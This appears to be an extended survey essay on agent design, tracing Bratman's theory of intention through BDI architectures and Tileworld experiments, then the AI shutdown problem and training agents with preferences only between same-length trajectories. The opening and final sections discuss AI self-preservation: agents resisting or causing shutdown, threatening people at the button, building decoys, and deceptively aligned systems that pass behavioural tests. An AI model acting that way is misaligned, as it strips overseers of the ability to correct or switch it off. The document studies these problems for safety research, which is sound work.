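Weeks of work are the wrong measure if the experiment could injure people who had no say in it. A one-in-a-million chance of a harm equivalent to 6 million person-weeks, or about 115,000 years of human life, would cancel the toy agent's net gain of 6 weeks. Nobody thinks a toy agent carries such a risk, but Altair objects to building powerful agents because of this kind of risk.

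If he is right about the risk, the objection rules out building those agents as experiments, but not building weaker ones. The CoinRun agent pursued the wrong goal inside a video game, where the worst it could do was miss a coin, and people still learned something from it about how goals go wrong in training.

Altair's own examples also support experiments of this kind. He points out that cosmologists worked out the origin of the universe without being able to intervene in it, but they had telescopes and a great deal of physics that other people had tested in laboratories. He also points out that nuclear physicists got the first reactions and detonations mostly right at the first attempt. Before Enrico Fermi's group started the first self-sustaining chain reaction in 1942, they had built a series of smaller piles that could not sustain one, and used measurements from these to predict when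 a larger pile would.

The comparison works only if weak agents are a guide to strong ones, as small piles were to large ones. Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. They describe a possible system that understands its training objective but pursues it only as a means to some other goal, and only while doing so is useful. A less capable agent might be unable to do this, so experiments on it would not reveal the problem, and a more capable one might pass every behavioural test. Researchers who want to work up gradually from safe agents to dangerous ones would also need evidence about what is going on inside the agents.

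## From a theory of intention to an agent tested in a simulated world

In 1987 the philosopher Michael Bratman published *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, a book about how people's plans shape their later thinking. By 1991 he and two AI researchers had turned part of it into a design for an agent. Other researchers had written logics of intention, and two teams had tested agents in a simulated world called Tileworld. Each group kept some of Bratman's claims and dropped others, so a Tileworld agent's scores may be evidence for only part of his theory.

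### Bratman's theory of intention

An older view in philosophy explains action by beliefs and desires alone. Someone who walks to a bookshop wants a certain book and believes that the shop sells it, and on this view there is nothing more to intending to go. Bratman disagreed, and four of his claims matter for what engineers did later:

- Intentions are not reducible to beliefs and desires.
- Intentions resist reconsideration. Once people have settled a question, they do not normally reopen it.
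- Intentions rule out incompatible options. People can want two things that they cannot both have, but they cannot rationally intend both.
- Intentions help agents that have limited time to think.

Suppose you have time to visit only one of two bookshops, and your beliefs and desires don't favour either. Once you choose the first, you start working out which bus goes there and stop thinking about the second, although you like it as much as before. Bratman would say that you have gained an intention. A defender of the older view can reply that you have gained only a belief about where you will go and a desire not to waste the thinking you have done. Both sides agree about what you will do next, so watching you is unlikely to show which is right.

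Unlike the other claims, the one about limited time predicts that some agents will do better than others. It also gives a reason for two of those claims. An agent that could instantly work out its best action at every moment would have much less need to stick to a plan or ignore alternatives. Real agents take time to think, and the world may change while they do.

### The architecture of 1988

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, described an architecture for an agent of this kind. (Martha Pollack is not the John Pollock who wrote OSCAR.) They thought two research traditions had each dealt with half of the problem. AI planning researchers wrote programs that searched for steps to reach a goal, but usually assumed that the world would not change during the search. Decision theorists explained how to choose among options, but took the list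 of options as given and ignored the time it takes to choose.

The design has four stores of information. One holds the agent's beliefs and another its desires. A third, the plan library, holds recipes, which are beliefs about which actions help achieve which effects. The fourth holds the agent's intentions, organised into the plans it has adopted. An agent can therefore know a recipe for mending a screen without intending to mend one.

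Four processes work on these stores. Suppose the agent intends to read a certain book today.

1. The means-end reasoner looks for ways to fill in the plan, and proposes borrowing the book from the library or buying it. It can wait, but it must run before the plan becomes too sketchy to carry out.
2. The opportunity analyser proposes options that come from changes in the world and not from any existing plan. If a friend turns up and suggests a trip to the coast, this process puts the trip forward.
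3. The filtering process checks each option. Its compatibility filter passes those that fit the agent's existing plans and stops the rest. The trip to the coast would leave no time to read, so the filter stops it.
4. The deliberation process weighs the options that are left, and turns its choice into a new intention.

Plans in this design are partial. The agent decides to buy the book but leaves open how to get to the shop and how to pay. This saves work, since the details of a distant plan often turn out to be wrong, and stops the filter from blocking too much. A plan to spend all one's cash on lunch conflicts with a plan to pay cash for a book, but not with a plan just to buy the book, because one can use a credit card.

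The filter saves time only if it takes much less computation than deliberation. Bratman and colleagues suggest, for example, that it could check only whether two activities overlap in time or place, which a computer can often do quickly. They accept that such a simple filter will make mistakes. A "leaky" filter lets through some options that conflict with the agent's plans, and a "clogged" one blocks some that do not.

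An agent that never considered options that conflict with its plan would sometimes carry on with a foolish plan. The filtering process therefore has a second part, the override, which runs alongside the compatibility filter. The designer gives the override a list of conditions, such as a large saving or a serious danger. If a conflicting option meets one of them, the agent suspends the relevant part of its plan and deliberates between that part and the new option. Otherwise it never considers the option.

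### When second thoughts are worth having

Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when a conflicting option makes it reconsider, and bold when it carries on regardless. Their example is a robot, Rosie, that goes to repair a computer display and brings a new picture tube.

| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Was that the right policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Reconsiders, and turns it up | Yes, because it saves an expensive tube |
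| The old tube can be repaired | Reconsiders, and repairs it | No, because repair is only slightly better and the decision took too long |
| The old tube can be repaired but will soon fail again | Reconsiders, and replaces it anyway | No, because the thinking changed nothing |
| A spare tube of another kind, which is worse | Carries on | Yes |
| A spare tube that is slightly better and easy to compare | Carries on | No |
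| A spare tube that is slightly better but slow to compare | Carries on | Yes, because comparing would have held up more important work |

No designer can get every row right. An agent that deliberated only when doing so would lead to a worthwhile change would have to know the outcome in advance, in which case, Bratman and colleagues point out, it might as well switch plans without deliberating. A designer can at best choose a policy that works on average, and reducing one kind of mistake makes the other more likely.

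The designer's problem can be put as an inequality. Let $q$ be the chance that thinking again about some type of option would change the plan, $g$ the average benefit when it does, and $c$ the cost of the thinking. Reconsidering that type of option pays on average if

$$qg > c$$

Suppose that comparing two tubes takes Rosie 5 minutes and that one time in ten it saves 20 minutes. The average saving is 2 minutes, so Rosie should ignore spare tubes, even though this will occasionally waste 15 minutes. If an alternative to replacing the tube saves an hour one time in five, it is worth 5 minutes' thought. The hard part is that Rosie has to sort the option into a type before thinking about it, using only features it can check in almost no time.

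The 1988 architecture has a place for all four of Bratman's claims but does not support them equally. A separate box for intentions in a diagram does not show that intentions are irreducible, since a designer can draw as many boxes as seem useful. Hitchcock (2002), in *Pollock on Practical Reasoning*, argues that OSCAR's seven-component model of practical reasoning is better than Bratman's three-component model.

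### The BDI loop

Engineers call designs like this belief-desire-intention (BDI) architectures. According to *Planning Agents*, an account on John Pollock's website, the first implemented was the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky described in 1987. PRS had a database of beliefs, a set of goals, a library of ready-made plans and a structure that held the plans the system had chosen to carry out.

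Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) teach students to split practical reasoning into deliberation, which decides what to achieve and produces intentions, and means-ends reasoning, which decides how to achieve it and produces plans. A simple BDI program alternates between the two:

```
repeat forever:
    beliefs = update(beliefs, sensor readings)
    if plan is finished, or plan is impossible,
            or reconsider(beliefs, intentions):
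        options    = find_options(beliefs, intentions)
        intentions = deliberate(beliefs, options, intentions)
        plan       = make_plan(beliefs, intentions)
    do the next step of plan
```

The function `reconsider` controls how committed the agent is. If it always returns "yes", the agent rethinks everything before each step. If it always returns "no", the agent finishes every plan it can.

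This is already a change from the 1988 design, in which the agent first notices a particular option, such as the contrast knob, and the override then determines whether that option deserves attention. In the loop, the program has not yet generated any options when it decides whether to think again, so it has less information for that decision. A programmer can restore the original order, but has to do so deliberately.

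### Logics of intention

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque set out the best-known logic of intention in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). They began with beliefs and goals and defined a persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal that $p$ if it meets three conditions:

- It has the goal that $p$ will be true later.
- It believes that $p$ is false now.
- It will not drop the goal until it believes either that $p$ is true or that $p$ never will be.

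Roughly, then, an agent intends an action if it has the persistent goal of doing it and of believing, just beforehand, that it is about to do it. The belief requirement excludes accidents. If I intend to break a vase but trip on the way and knock it over, I have not done what I intended. Cohen and Levesque also defined a weaker version in which the agent may drop the goal when the reason for it no longer holds. For example, someone who intends to buy a book for a friend can stop on learning that the friend already has it.

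This logic preserves Bratman's claim that intentions resist reconsideration, but it conflicts with his claim that they are irreducible, because it defines them in terms of beliefs, goals and how these persist over time. Cohen and Levesque might say that persistence is the extra ingredient Bratman wanted. If so, the dispute is about whether a pattern in beliefs and goals over time counts as a separate state, which a working program would not help to settle.

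Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff sided with Bratman. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), they made intention a basic notion alongside belief and goal, and described the future as a tree whose branches are the ways that things might go. They then wrote different degrees of commitment as different axioms. For what they call a single-minded agent, the axiom is

$$\text{INTEND}(A\Diamond p) \;\to\; A\big(\text{INTEND}(A\Diamond p)\;\,U\;\,(\text{BEL}(p) \vee \neg\text{BEL}(E\Diamond p))\big)$$

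Here $A$ means "on every branch", $E$ means "on some branch", $\Diamond$ means "eventually" and $U$ means "until". An agent that intends to bring about $p$ keeps that intention until it believes that $p$ is true or no longer believes that $p$ is possible. A blindly committed agent drops the intention only when it believes that $p$ is true. An open-minded agent also drops it when $p$ is no longer one of its goals.

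These axioms leave out the override. Suppose a single-minded Rosie intends to replace the tube, then finds the contrast turned down. It still believes that replacing the tube is possible, so the axiom requires it to keep the intention. An open-minded Rosie could drop the intention, but the logic does not specify when a better option should make it do so.

The logics also leave out Bratman's point about limited time. In both, an agent believes every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real agent could work out. Thinking takes no time in these logics, so they cannot express why an agent with limited time should stick to its plans. An engineer might still use such a logic to specify what an agent should do, without expecting the agent to reason in it, but someone would then have to show that the program meets the specification.

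### AgentSpeak(L)

For most of the programs in use, nobody could show that the program satisfied a BDI logic. PRS and its successors stored beliefs and intentions as ordinary lists, and their programmers did not derive the rules for updating the lists from axioms. Checking a program against an expressive BDI logic usually required too much computation.

Rao tried to close the gap from the other end in *AgentSpeak(L)* (1996). He took a simplified version of PRS and gave it an exact definition as a programming language. A program in AgentSpeak(L) consists of beliefs and plans. For example, an agent that collects tiles and puts them in holes might have this plan:

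```
+hole(X,Y) : carrying(tile) <- !at(X,Y); drop(tile).
```

The part before the colon is the event that triggers the plan, here a new belief that there is a hole at (X,Y). The part between the colon and the arrow is a condition, here that the agent must be carrying a tile. The part after the arrow is what the agent should do. The exclamation mark introduces a subgoal, here to be at (X,Y), and the agent looks for a plan to achieve it only when it reaches that step in the plan.

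On each cycle the program selects an event, finds the plans whose trigger and condition match, selects one of them and adds it to its intentions, each of which is a stack of partly completed plans. It then selects an intention and carries out one step of it. Rao defined these operations precisely enough that one can work out by hand what a given program may do next. But he left the selection of events, plans and intentions to functions that the programmer supplies, and most of what Bratman would call deliberation happens in those functions.

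| Bratman's claim | 1988 architecture | Cohen and Levesque's logic | Rao and Georgeff's logic | AgentSpeak(L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentions are irreducible | Separate store | Dropped, since intention is defined from beliefs and goals | Kept as a basic notion | Separate data structure |
| They resist reconsideration | Yes, unless the override applies | Yes, until achieved or thought impossible | Yes, to a degree that depends on the axiom | Yes, a plan normally runs until it finishes or fails |
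| They rule out incompatible options | Filter checks each option | Goals must be consistent | Intentions must be consistent | Not enforced |
| They save thinking time | The main purpose | Not represented | Not represented | Partly, by looking up ready-made plans |

An AgentSpeak(L) agent can adopt one plan to go north and another to go south, and alternate between their steps, unless the programmer prevents it. Bratman thought intentions save us from this kind of muddle. However, his idea that people fill in their plans as they go along is built into how the language handles subgoals.

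### Experiments in Tileworld

None of this shows whether commitment helps. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) presents a simulated world for testing this. An agent moves around a grid, avoiding obstacles and pushing tiles into holes. Tiles, holes and obstacles appear and vanish while the agent moves or thinks. Each hole is worth points, and the researcher can adjust how fast the world changes and how much the holes differ in value and difficulty.

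Their agent had a filter and an override based on the 1988 design. While working on one hole, it ignored others unless they were worth more by a set margin, and raising the margin made it bolder. These first experiments were a limited test of the theory. Pollack later pointed out that the agent had only one type of goal and got the same score however it filled a hole. Extra deliberation could therefore gain it very little, which made it hard to study whether deliberation was worth the time it took.

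Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, simplified the world further, so that the agent scored just by reaching a hole. They varied three things. The rate of change was the speed of the world's clock relative to the agent's. The planning cost was the time the agent took to make a plan. The degree of commitment was the number of steps that the agent took before it reconsidered, from one step for the most cautious agent to the whole plan for the boldest. They measured effectiveness as a proportion:

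$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{\text{points scored}}{\text{total value of all the holes that appeared}}$$

All the agents became less effective as the world sped up. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly or planning took a long time, because cautious ones spent their time planning instead of moving. When planning took little time and the world changed quickly, cautious agents did better, because they noticed when a hole had gone and turned to another. Bold agents also improved if they reconsidered whenever the hole they were heading for vanished, a simple kind of override.

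A rough calculation shows why planning cost and rate of change both matter. Suppose that there is always a hole 10 steps away, that each step takes one tick of the clock, that making a plan takes $p$ ticks, and that a hole vanishes at a constant rate $\lambda$ per tick. A bold agent plans once, so it arrives after $T_b = 10 + p$ ticks. A cautious agent plans before every step, so it needs $T_c = 10(1+p)$ ticks. The chance that a hole lasts for $T$ ticks is $e^{-\lambda T}$. The bold agent walks all the way even if the hole has gone, while the cautious one turns to another hole as soon as the first vanishes. The average number of holes that they reach per tick is therefore

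$$\text{bold: } \frac{e^{-\lambda T_b}}{T_b} \qquad\qquad \text{cautious: } \frac{\lambda}{e^{\lambda T_c}-1}$$

| Planning time per plan | Rate at which holes vanish | Bold agent, holes per 1,000 ticks | Cautious agent, holes per 1,000 ticks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ticks | 0.01 (slow) | 89.5 | 86.0 |
| 0.1 ticks | 0.1 (fast) | 36.1 | 49.9 |
| 1 tick | 0.01 (slow) | 81.4 | 45.2 |
| 1 tick | 0.1 (fast) | 30.3 | 15.7 |

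The cautious agent wins only when planning takes little time and the world changes quickly, which agrees with Kinny and Georgeff. The calculation leaves out obstacles, differences in value and new holes that appear close by, so it could easily have been wrong about an agent that faces all of them. The experiment is evidence that these complications do not reverse the pattern.

### A larger replication

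In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the experiment in a richer Tileworld that gave the agent more to reason about. Tiles and holes now had shapes, and the agent earned more for matching them. It could also stockpile tiles, and it had to fetch fuel, which it used faster the more tiles it carried. She used the filter from the 1988 design, whereas Kinny and Georgeff had used a modified one.

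She compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, running 51 trials of each combination, or 7,854 in all. Each trial lasted 80,000 ticks, where a tick is the time the agent takes to move one square. The least committed agent stopped to consider every change it noticed, and the most committed one rarely reconsidered its plan before finishing it.

More committed agents tended to do better. The gap in effectiveness between the most and least committed agents was modest, never more than about 0.11, but at most speeds it was too consistent to be chance. The table gives the $t$ statistic, which is the gap divided by a measure of its uncertainty, for some of these speeds. With this many trials, a value above about 2 would be unlikely if the two agents were equally good.

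| Rate of change | 1 | 3 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t$ | 1.12 | 3.13 | 5.73 | 7.00 | 3.16 | 2.26 | 0.71 |

In the slowest world, an agent could sometimes complete every task, and the scores varied so much that they hid any difference between the agents. In the fastest world, both agents failed at nearly everything. Pollack also found that, beyond a certain point, extra commitment stopped helping and extra caution stopped hurting.

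The gap in effectiveness grew as the world sped up, reached a peak and then shrank. Pollack attributes this to two opposing influences. In a faster world the agent has more options to filter out and less time to spare, so commitment helps more. But the agent also completes a smaller share of its tasks, so missing a good one because of the filter matters more.

This may be right, but the same rise and fall can appear without any missed opportunities. In the rough calculation with a planning time of 1 tick, the chance of reaching a given hole before it vanishes is $e^{-11\lambda}$ for the bold agent and $e^{-20\lambda}$ for the cautious one. The gap is 0.009 when $\lambda$ is 0.001, rises to 0.217 when $\lambda$ is 0.066, and falls to 0.034 when $\lambda$ is 0.3, because both agents then rarely reach a hole in time. The ratio of the bold agent's chance to the cautious one's keeps growing, from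 about 1.01 to 1.8 and then to 15. To show that missed opportunities matter, one would have to count them, or at least check whether the ratio falls as well as the gap.

The two experiments also gave different results in fast worlds. Commitment did no harm at any speed Pollack tried, while Kinny and Georgeff's cautious agents sometimes beat their bold ones. This is possibly because deliberation takes longer in Pollack's richer world, so the agents there were always in the position of those in the bottom half of the table of bold and cautious agents. The different filters could also explain the difference.

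### Whether a toy world can teach anything general

In 1993 Steve Hanks, Martha Pollack and Paul Cohen (not the Philip Cohen who worked on the logic of intention) wrote an article about testbeds in *AI Magazine*, in which they disagreed about the value of experiments like these. Cohen (1995) returns to the question in *Experimental Methods for Artificial Intelligence* and quotes Hanks's case at length in a section called *Ecological Validity*.

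Hanks thought the Tileworld agents were not significant progress in themselves. They had at most four basic actions, and they had complete and perfect information about the world without having to work to get it. Their goals were all of the same form and hardly affected one another, and they never had to reason about the indirect effects of their actions. He concluded the experiments were useful only if they would help people design more interesting agents. Defenders of the experiments therefore had to argue that one can study a few aspects of the world in isolation and find principles that still hold when the simplifications are removed.

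Pollack defends the simplicity as deliberate. She and her colleagues had given up realism, "in the short run, at least", to change one condition at a time, which would be very difficult in a real application. She concludes only that the results show filtering is feasible in Tileworld and suggest it is worth trying in more complex systems. She also makes the testable prediction that the value of filtering will rise and fall in a similar way elsewhere, with a peak whose position depends on how demanding reasoning is and how much the agent loses by missing opportunities.

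Cohen agreed with Hanks about the danger but did not think it was inevitable. He compared it to Ulric Neisser's 1976 complaint about vision experiments that show people images for a tiny fraction of a second. Neisser said that such displays "come very close to not existing at all" and doubted that they reveal much about ordinary seeing. Cohen's remedy is to start from a research question. The results of an experiment that merely measures how well a program performs generalise only by luck, but an experiment that answers a question other people are asking is likely to interest them too. He had long thought that AI needed better experimental methods. Cohen and Howe complained that other sciences have standard experimental methods, while AI researchers have faith "that building programs is somehow informative".

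Hanks is surely right about the numbers. There is no reason to expect commitment to be most valuable at a rate of change of 20 outside Pollack's version of Tileworld. The relation between planning effort, rate of change and commitment is more likely to hold elsewhere, because its explanation does not depend on tiles.

The explanation also helps to predict what would happen without some of the simplifications on Hanks's list. Commitment would look better if looking at the world took time, because a cautious agent would spend that time at every step. It would also look better if abandoning a half-finished job left a mess, as it would if Rosie had already taken the display apart. Caution would look better if a plan could do serious damage once circumstances had changed, since the worst that can happen to a Tileworld agent is a wasted walk. A researcher could test these predictions by adding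 one complication at a time. Until somebody has done so for the conditions in a real application, the Tileworld results justify measuring the value of commitment there but not assuming it.

### Which of Bratman's claims the experiments test

The experiments bear most directly on Bratman's claim that intentions help agents with limited time to think. They support a version of it: agents that plan slowly score better in some changing worlds if they seldom reconsider their intentions. This is a reason to design such agents to resist reconsideration, though whether it applies depends on the environment.

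These experiments are weaker evidence about whether ruling out incompatible options helps. In Kinny and Georgeff's experiment, commitment meant how long the agent waited before reconsidering its options, and an agent can wait without checking whether any of them conflict with its plan. Pollack used the original filter, but she varied how strongly the agent applied it. To find out whether compatibility matters, a researcher could compare that agent with one that ignores the same number of new options at random. If the two did equally well, the benefit would come from thinking less often, not from which options the agent ignores.

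The scores have no bearing on whether intentions can be reduced to beliefs and desires. We could instead describe the bold agent as having a strong desire to finish what it has started, and its program and score would be the same.

The experiments concern the design of artificial agents, which Bratman himself separates from the study of human rationality. In a later paper on the stability of intention, he discusses two-tier consequentialism, which judges a decision by the general policy behind it and the policy by its results. He argues that only a restricted form suits people, who reflect on their plans, but conjectures that the unrestricted form may be better suited to designing a planning agent with limited resources. Tileworld assesses agents this way, since it scores a policy over tens of thousands of ticks and ignores whether any single decision was sensible. If Bratman is right, a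 high score shows that a design is good without showing that a person who behaved the same way would be rational.

Engineers have since begun to apply the ideas to language-model agents, for which each further round of thought takes time and money. One example is a skill file, a set of written instructions that an agent loads when a task seems to call for it, in a format Anthropic introduced in October 2025. The file, some-claude-skills' *bratman-israel-pollack-1988-plans-resource-bounded-reasoning*, turns the 1988 paper into advice on partial planning, the cost of deliberation and how to set a threshold for reconsidering. Its instructions exclude cases where the cost of reconsidering is irrelevant.

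No results accompany the file, and there is reason to doubt that it would work as the 1988 design does. In that design the filter is separate from deliberation and takes much less computation. A language model told to ignore incompatible options has to work out which options are incompatible, and this takes the same reasoning that the filter was meant to save. An engineer could avoid the problem by writing the filter as ordinary code outside the model, so that a new message or search result reaches the model only if it passes a quick check. The engineer could then test the agent much as Kinny and Georgeff did, by varying how often the task changes, how much computation each call to the model takes and how readily the filter lets an interruption through.

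## From theorems about shutdown to trained agents

An agent with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can do little to advance that goal once it is off. The shutdown problem is to design a useful agent that neither prevents nor causes the pressing of its off switch. Researchers first stated the problem for idealised agents that maximise expected utility, then proved theorems about a wider class of agents, and have recently trained small agents and language models to meet a condition that the theorems suggested.

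### The price of being switched off

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the problem its standard form. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, and they chose shutdown as a small, exact example of correction. An agent that solves their version of the problem meets five requirements:

- It shuts down when someone presses the button.
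- It does not try to stop anyone from pressing the button.
- It does not press the button itself or get someone else to.
- Any agents that it builds also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise it pursues the goal that its programmers gave it.

Without the requirement about other agents, a program could comply by switching itself off and leaving a copy running. *Human Control* (2023) similarly counts a system as shut down only if its subagents have shut down too.

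Soares and colleagues proved that the obvious approach, rewarding the agent for shutting down, can give it a reason to influence whether people press the button. Suppose the agent scores points for its ordinary work if nobody presses the button, and gets a fixed payoff $c$ for switching off if somebody does. The agent will give up some of its work to keep people away from the button if $c$ is too low, or to get them to press it if $c$ is too high, perhaps by doing something harmful on purpose.

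For example, suppose the agent's work is worth 10 and there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will press the button. By sacrificing 1 unit of work, the agent can talk people out of it, which cuts the chance to 10 per cent, or alarm them, which raises it to 90 per cent. Its expected scores are

$$\text{leave alone: } 0.5 \times 10 + 0.5c \qquad \text{prevent: } 0.9 \times 9 + 0.1c \qquad \text{cause: } 0.1 \times 9 + 0.9c$$

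It prevents the press if $c$ is below 7.75 and causes it if $c$ is above 10.25. A payoff of 10 works here, but if manipulation carried no penalty, 10 would be the only payoff that worked, and the designers would have to know that value exactly.

Stuart Armstrong proposed a correction that keeps the utility of shutting down equal to the utility the agent expects from carrying on. The corrected agent has no reason to tamper with the button, but it acts as if shutdown were impossible, so it also has no reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues also considered penalising manipulation but thought it unpromising, because the agent would still have a reason to search for kinds of manipulation the penalty did not cover. They knew of no solution that met all five requirements.

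### Three theorems

The 2015 results apply to agents that maximise expected utility, and an agent can avoid sure losses without doing that. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved three theorems that assume less. He imagines an agent that can leave the button alone, try to stop someone from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it. At first, he assumes that these options differ only in how likely the button is to be pressed, so the agent gives up nothing by interfering.

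By his First Theorem, an agent that prefers staying on, however slightly, will reliably try to prevent the press, and one that prefers shutting down will reliably try to cause it. The theorem has six assumptions:

- Option set independence: which of two prospects the agent prefers does not depend on what else is on offer.
- Backward induction: the agent predicts what it would do at the next step and takes this into account now.
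- Indifference to attempted button manipulation: the agent does not mind having tried to influence the button, and cares only about what follows.
- Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries: if the agent is indifferent between two prospects, it does not care how probability is divided between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
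- Better chances: it prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of A and a correspondingly lower chance of B.

Suppose the agent prefers staying on, and the chance that its shutdown button is pressed is 50 per cent if it does nothing and 10 per cent if it interferes. By backward induction, it treats each option as a gamble between staying on and shutting down. Since it does not mind interfering in itself, the gambles differ only in their odds. By the better chances principle, it therefore prefers to interfere, which gives it a 90 per cent chance of staying on.

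An agent could escape this theorem by not caring whether it is on or off. The Second Theorem shows why a useful agent can seldom be indifferent in this way if its preferences are complete, meaning that it has no preferential gaps like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. The theorem also assumes option set independence and transitivity. In Thornley's example, an agent can find between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 2 in a long one, it must therefore prefer 4 in a short run to 2 in a long one. So for each short run, there is at most one long run that the agent finds equally good. Of the 36 pairs of a short run and a long run, the agent lacks a preference in at most 6, and in the remaining pairs, of which there are at least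 30, it has a reason to influence the button.

In practice interfering takes time and effort, which might seem enough to put the agent off. The Third Theorem drops the assumption that interference is free and concerns agents that are patient, meaning that they will sometimes accept less now for more later. It keeps completeness, transitivity and option set independence, and adds that the agent is indifferent between runs in which it does equally well at every step and someone presses the button at the same time. Suppose the fact-finder would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and does not mind whether it shuts down straight away or after a day of finding nothing. Then

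$$\langle 0,\ 101,\ \text{off} \rangle \;\succ\; \langle 50,\ 0,\ \text{off} \rangle \;\sim\; \langle 50,\ \text{off} \rangle$$

where $\succ$ means "preferred to" and $\sim$ marks indifference. The agent would give up 50 facts today to put off its shutdown and find 101 tomorrow. The more patient it is, the more it will give up, and an impatient agent is not much use.

The theorems show what follows if an agent has certain preferences, but not that companies will build agents with those preferences. When Thornley writes that such agents will "often" try to influence the button, he is not estimating a frequency. He uses the theorems mainly as a checklist, since a designer who wants to be sure that an agent will leave the button alone has to make it violate at least one of their assumptions.

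Training the agent to dislike tampering would violate the assumption that it does not mind interfering, but Thornley doubts that this is enough. An agent that has learned not to block people's way to the button might still build a decoy button, or threaten whoever is about to press the real one. Nobody can yet tell whether a trained agent dislikes tampering in general or has only learned to avoid particular tricks. A similar difficulty arose in CoinRun, where agents that always reached the coin in training had not learned to seek it.

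Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions the link between what an agent prefers and what it does when asked. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it has found in the street, but drops it on request. Thorstad explains this by distinguishing the dog's unconditional preferences from its conditional ones. This is a plausible account of obedience, and a designer might well want an agent like the dog. However, Thornley's agents also switch off when somebody presses the button. His theorems are about what they do beforehand, and an agent that always obeys requests may still learn to avoid receiving them, as a dog may learn to eat out of sight.

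### An agent that does not care how long it runs

Thornley gives up completeness. He proposes training agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST). A trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown. A fact-finder trained this way prefers finding 5 facts to finding 4 when the two runs are the same length, but has no preference between runs of different lengths, even if it would find 5 facts in one and none in the other.

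"Preference" here describes only behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. This definition makes the condition easy to measure, but one could object that an agent that chooses at random between long and short runs might also resist shutdown at random, perhaps half the time.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, reply that an agent at work in the world never gets to choose how long it will run. Each of its actions leaves several lengths possible, with different probabilities. Their argument that a POST agent will not resist shutdown needs further conditions, of which three matter most:

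- If the agent lacks a preference between two prospects, it prefers not to pay to shift probability from one to the other.
- It never chooses an option when it prefers another one that is available.
- Resisting shutdown is costly. For every way of resisting, there is a way of allowing shutdown that leaves the same lengths possible, is at least as good for the agent at each length, and is better at one or more of them.

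The first condition fits common sense, since someone who is happy to settle a question by tossing a coin would be foolish to pay to bias the coin. Together, the conditions imply that the agent always prefers some way of allowing shutdown to any way of resisting it. Thornley and colleagues call the argument "somewhat speculative" because it depends on how advanced agents will behave.

Thornley published a stronger result in 2025. As Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, state it, POST and some other conditions imply that if two options X and Y leave the same finite set of lengths possible, the agent chooses X whenever

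$$\sum_{l} u(X \mid l) \;>\; \sum_{l} u(Y \mid l)$$

where $u(X \mid l)$ is how well the agent does under X if it runs for length $l$. The formula does not include the probability of each length, so making a long run more likely gains the agent nothing. It behaves like a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect when they will die.

The condition that resistance is costly seems the least likely to hold. Suppose an agent could move to a faster computer that also happens to be hard to switch off. If the faster computer helps with the agent's work however long the agent runs, moving has no downside for the agent, so a POST agent will move. Although it isn't trying to avoid shutdown, it has no reason to avoid making shutdown harder as a side effect.

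Another proposal, from Goldstein and Robinson's *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024), is to give the agent the goal of being shut down and have it work for people as a means to that end. Thornley and colleagues object that the agent might misbehave to get itself shut down, though Goldstein and Robinson think their proposal can deal with this. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) arrives at incomplete preferences differently, through a game in which the agent can block its shutdown, cause it, or defer to a person.

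### Rewarding variety

Thornley and colleagues tested whether training could produce a POST agent, using small grids in which an agent moves around and collects coins. In their main example, a run ends after 4 moves unless the agent steps on a button that adds 4 more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. An agent rewarded only for coins learns to press the button nearly every time.

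To teach the agent to vary the length of its runs, the researchers had it play the same grid many times in a row and reduced its reward whenever it repeated an earlier length. They also kept it from telling one run from another, so it couldn't alternate between long and short runs, and its best option was to choose at random.

A simplified case with two rounds shows why. Suppose the best coin earns 1 at either length, and repeating a length multiplies the reward by 0.9. An agent that always chooses the same length earns $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$. One that chooses at random repeats itself half the time, so on average it earns $1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9 + 1) = 1.95$. If it chooses the long run with probability $p$, it can expect

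$$2 - 0.1\left[p^2 + (1-p)^2\right]$$

which is largest when $p$ is one half.

The reward in the experiment was slightly different. In round $i$, a coin of value $c$ earned

$$\lambda^{\,N - \frac{i-1}{k}} \left(\frac{c}{m}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is 0.9, $N$ is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, $k$ is the number of lengths available, and $m$ is the most that it could collect in a run of this length. Dividing by $m$ puts the best short run and the best long run on equal terms. In the second of two rounds, a repeated length multiplies the reward by $0.9^{1/2}$, or about 0.949, and a new length multiplies it by $0.9^{-1/2}$, or about 1.054. The totals are a little higher than in the simplified version, but random choice still wins, and over the 64 rounds that they used it wins easily.

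| Agent, always taking the best coin | Two rounds, simplified | Two rounds, full formula | 64 rounds, full formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the same length | 1.9 | 1.949 | 18.8 |
| Chooses at random | 1.95 | 2.001 | 66.9 |

The term $(i-1)/k$ is the same whichever length the agent chooses in that round. It keeps the rewards from shrinking over successive rounds.

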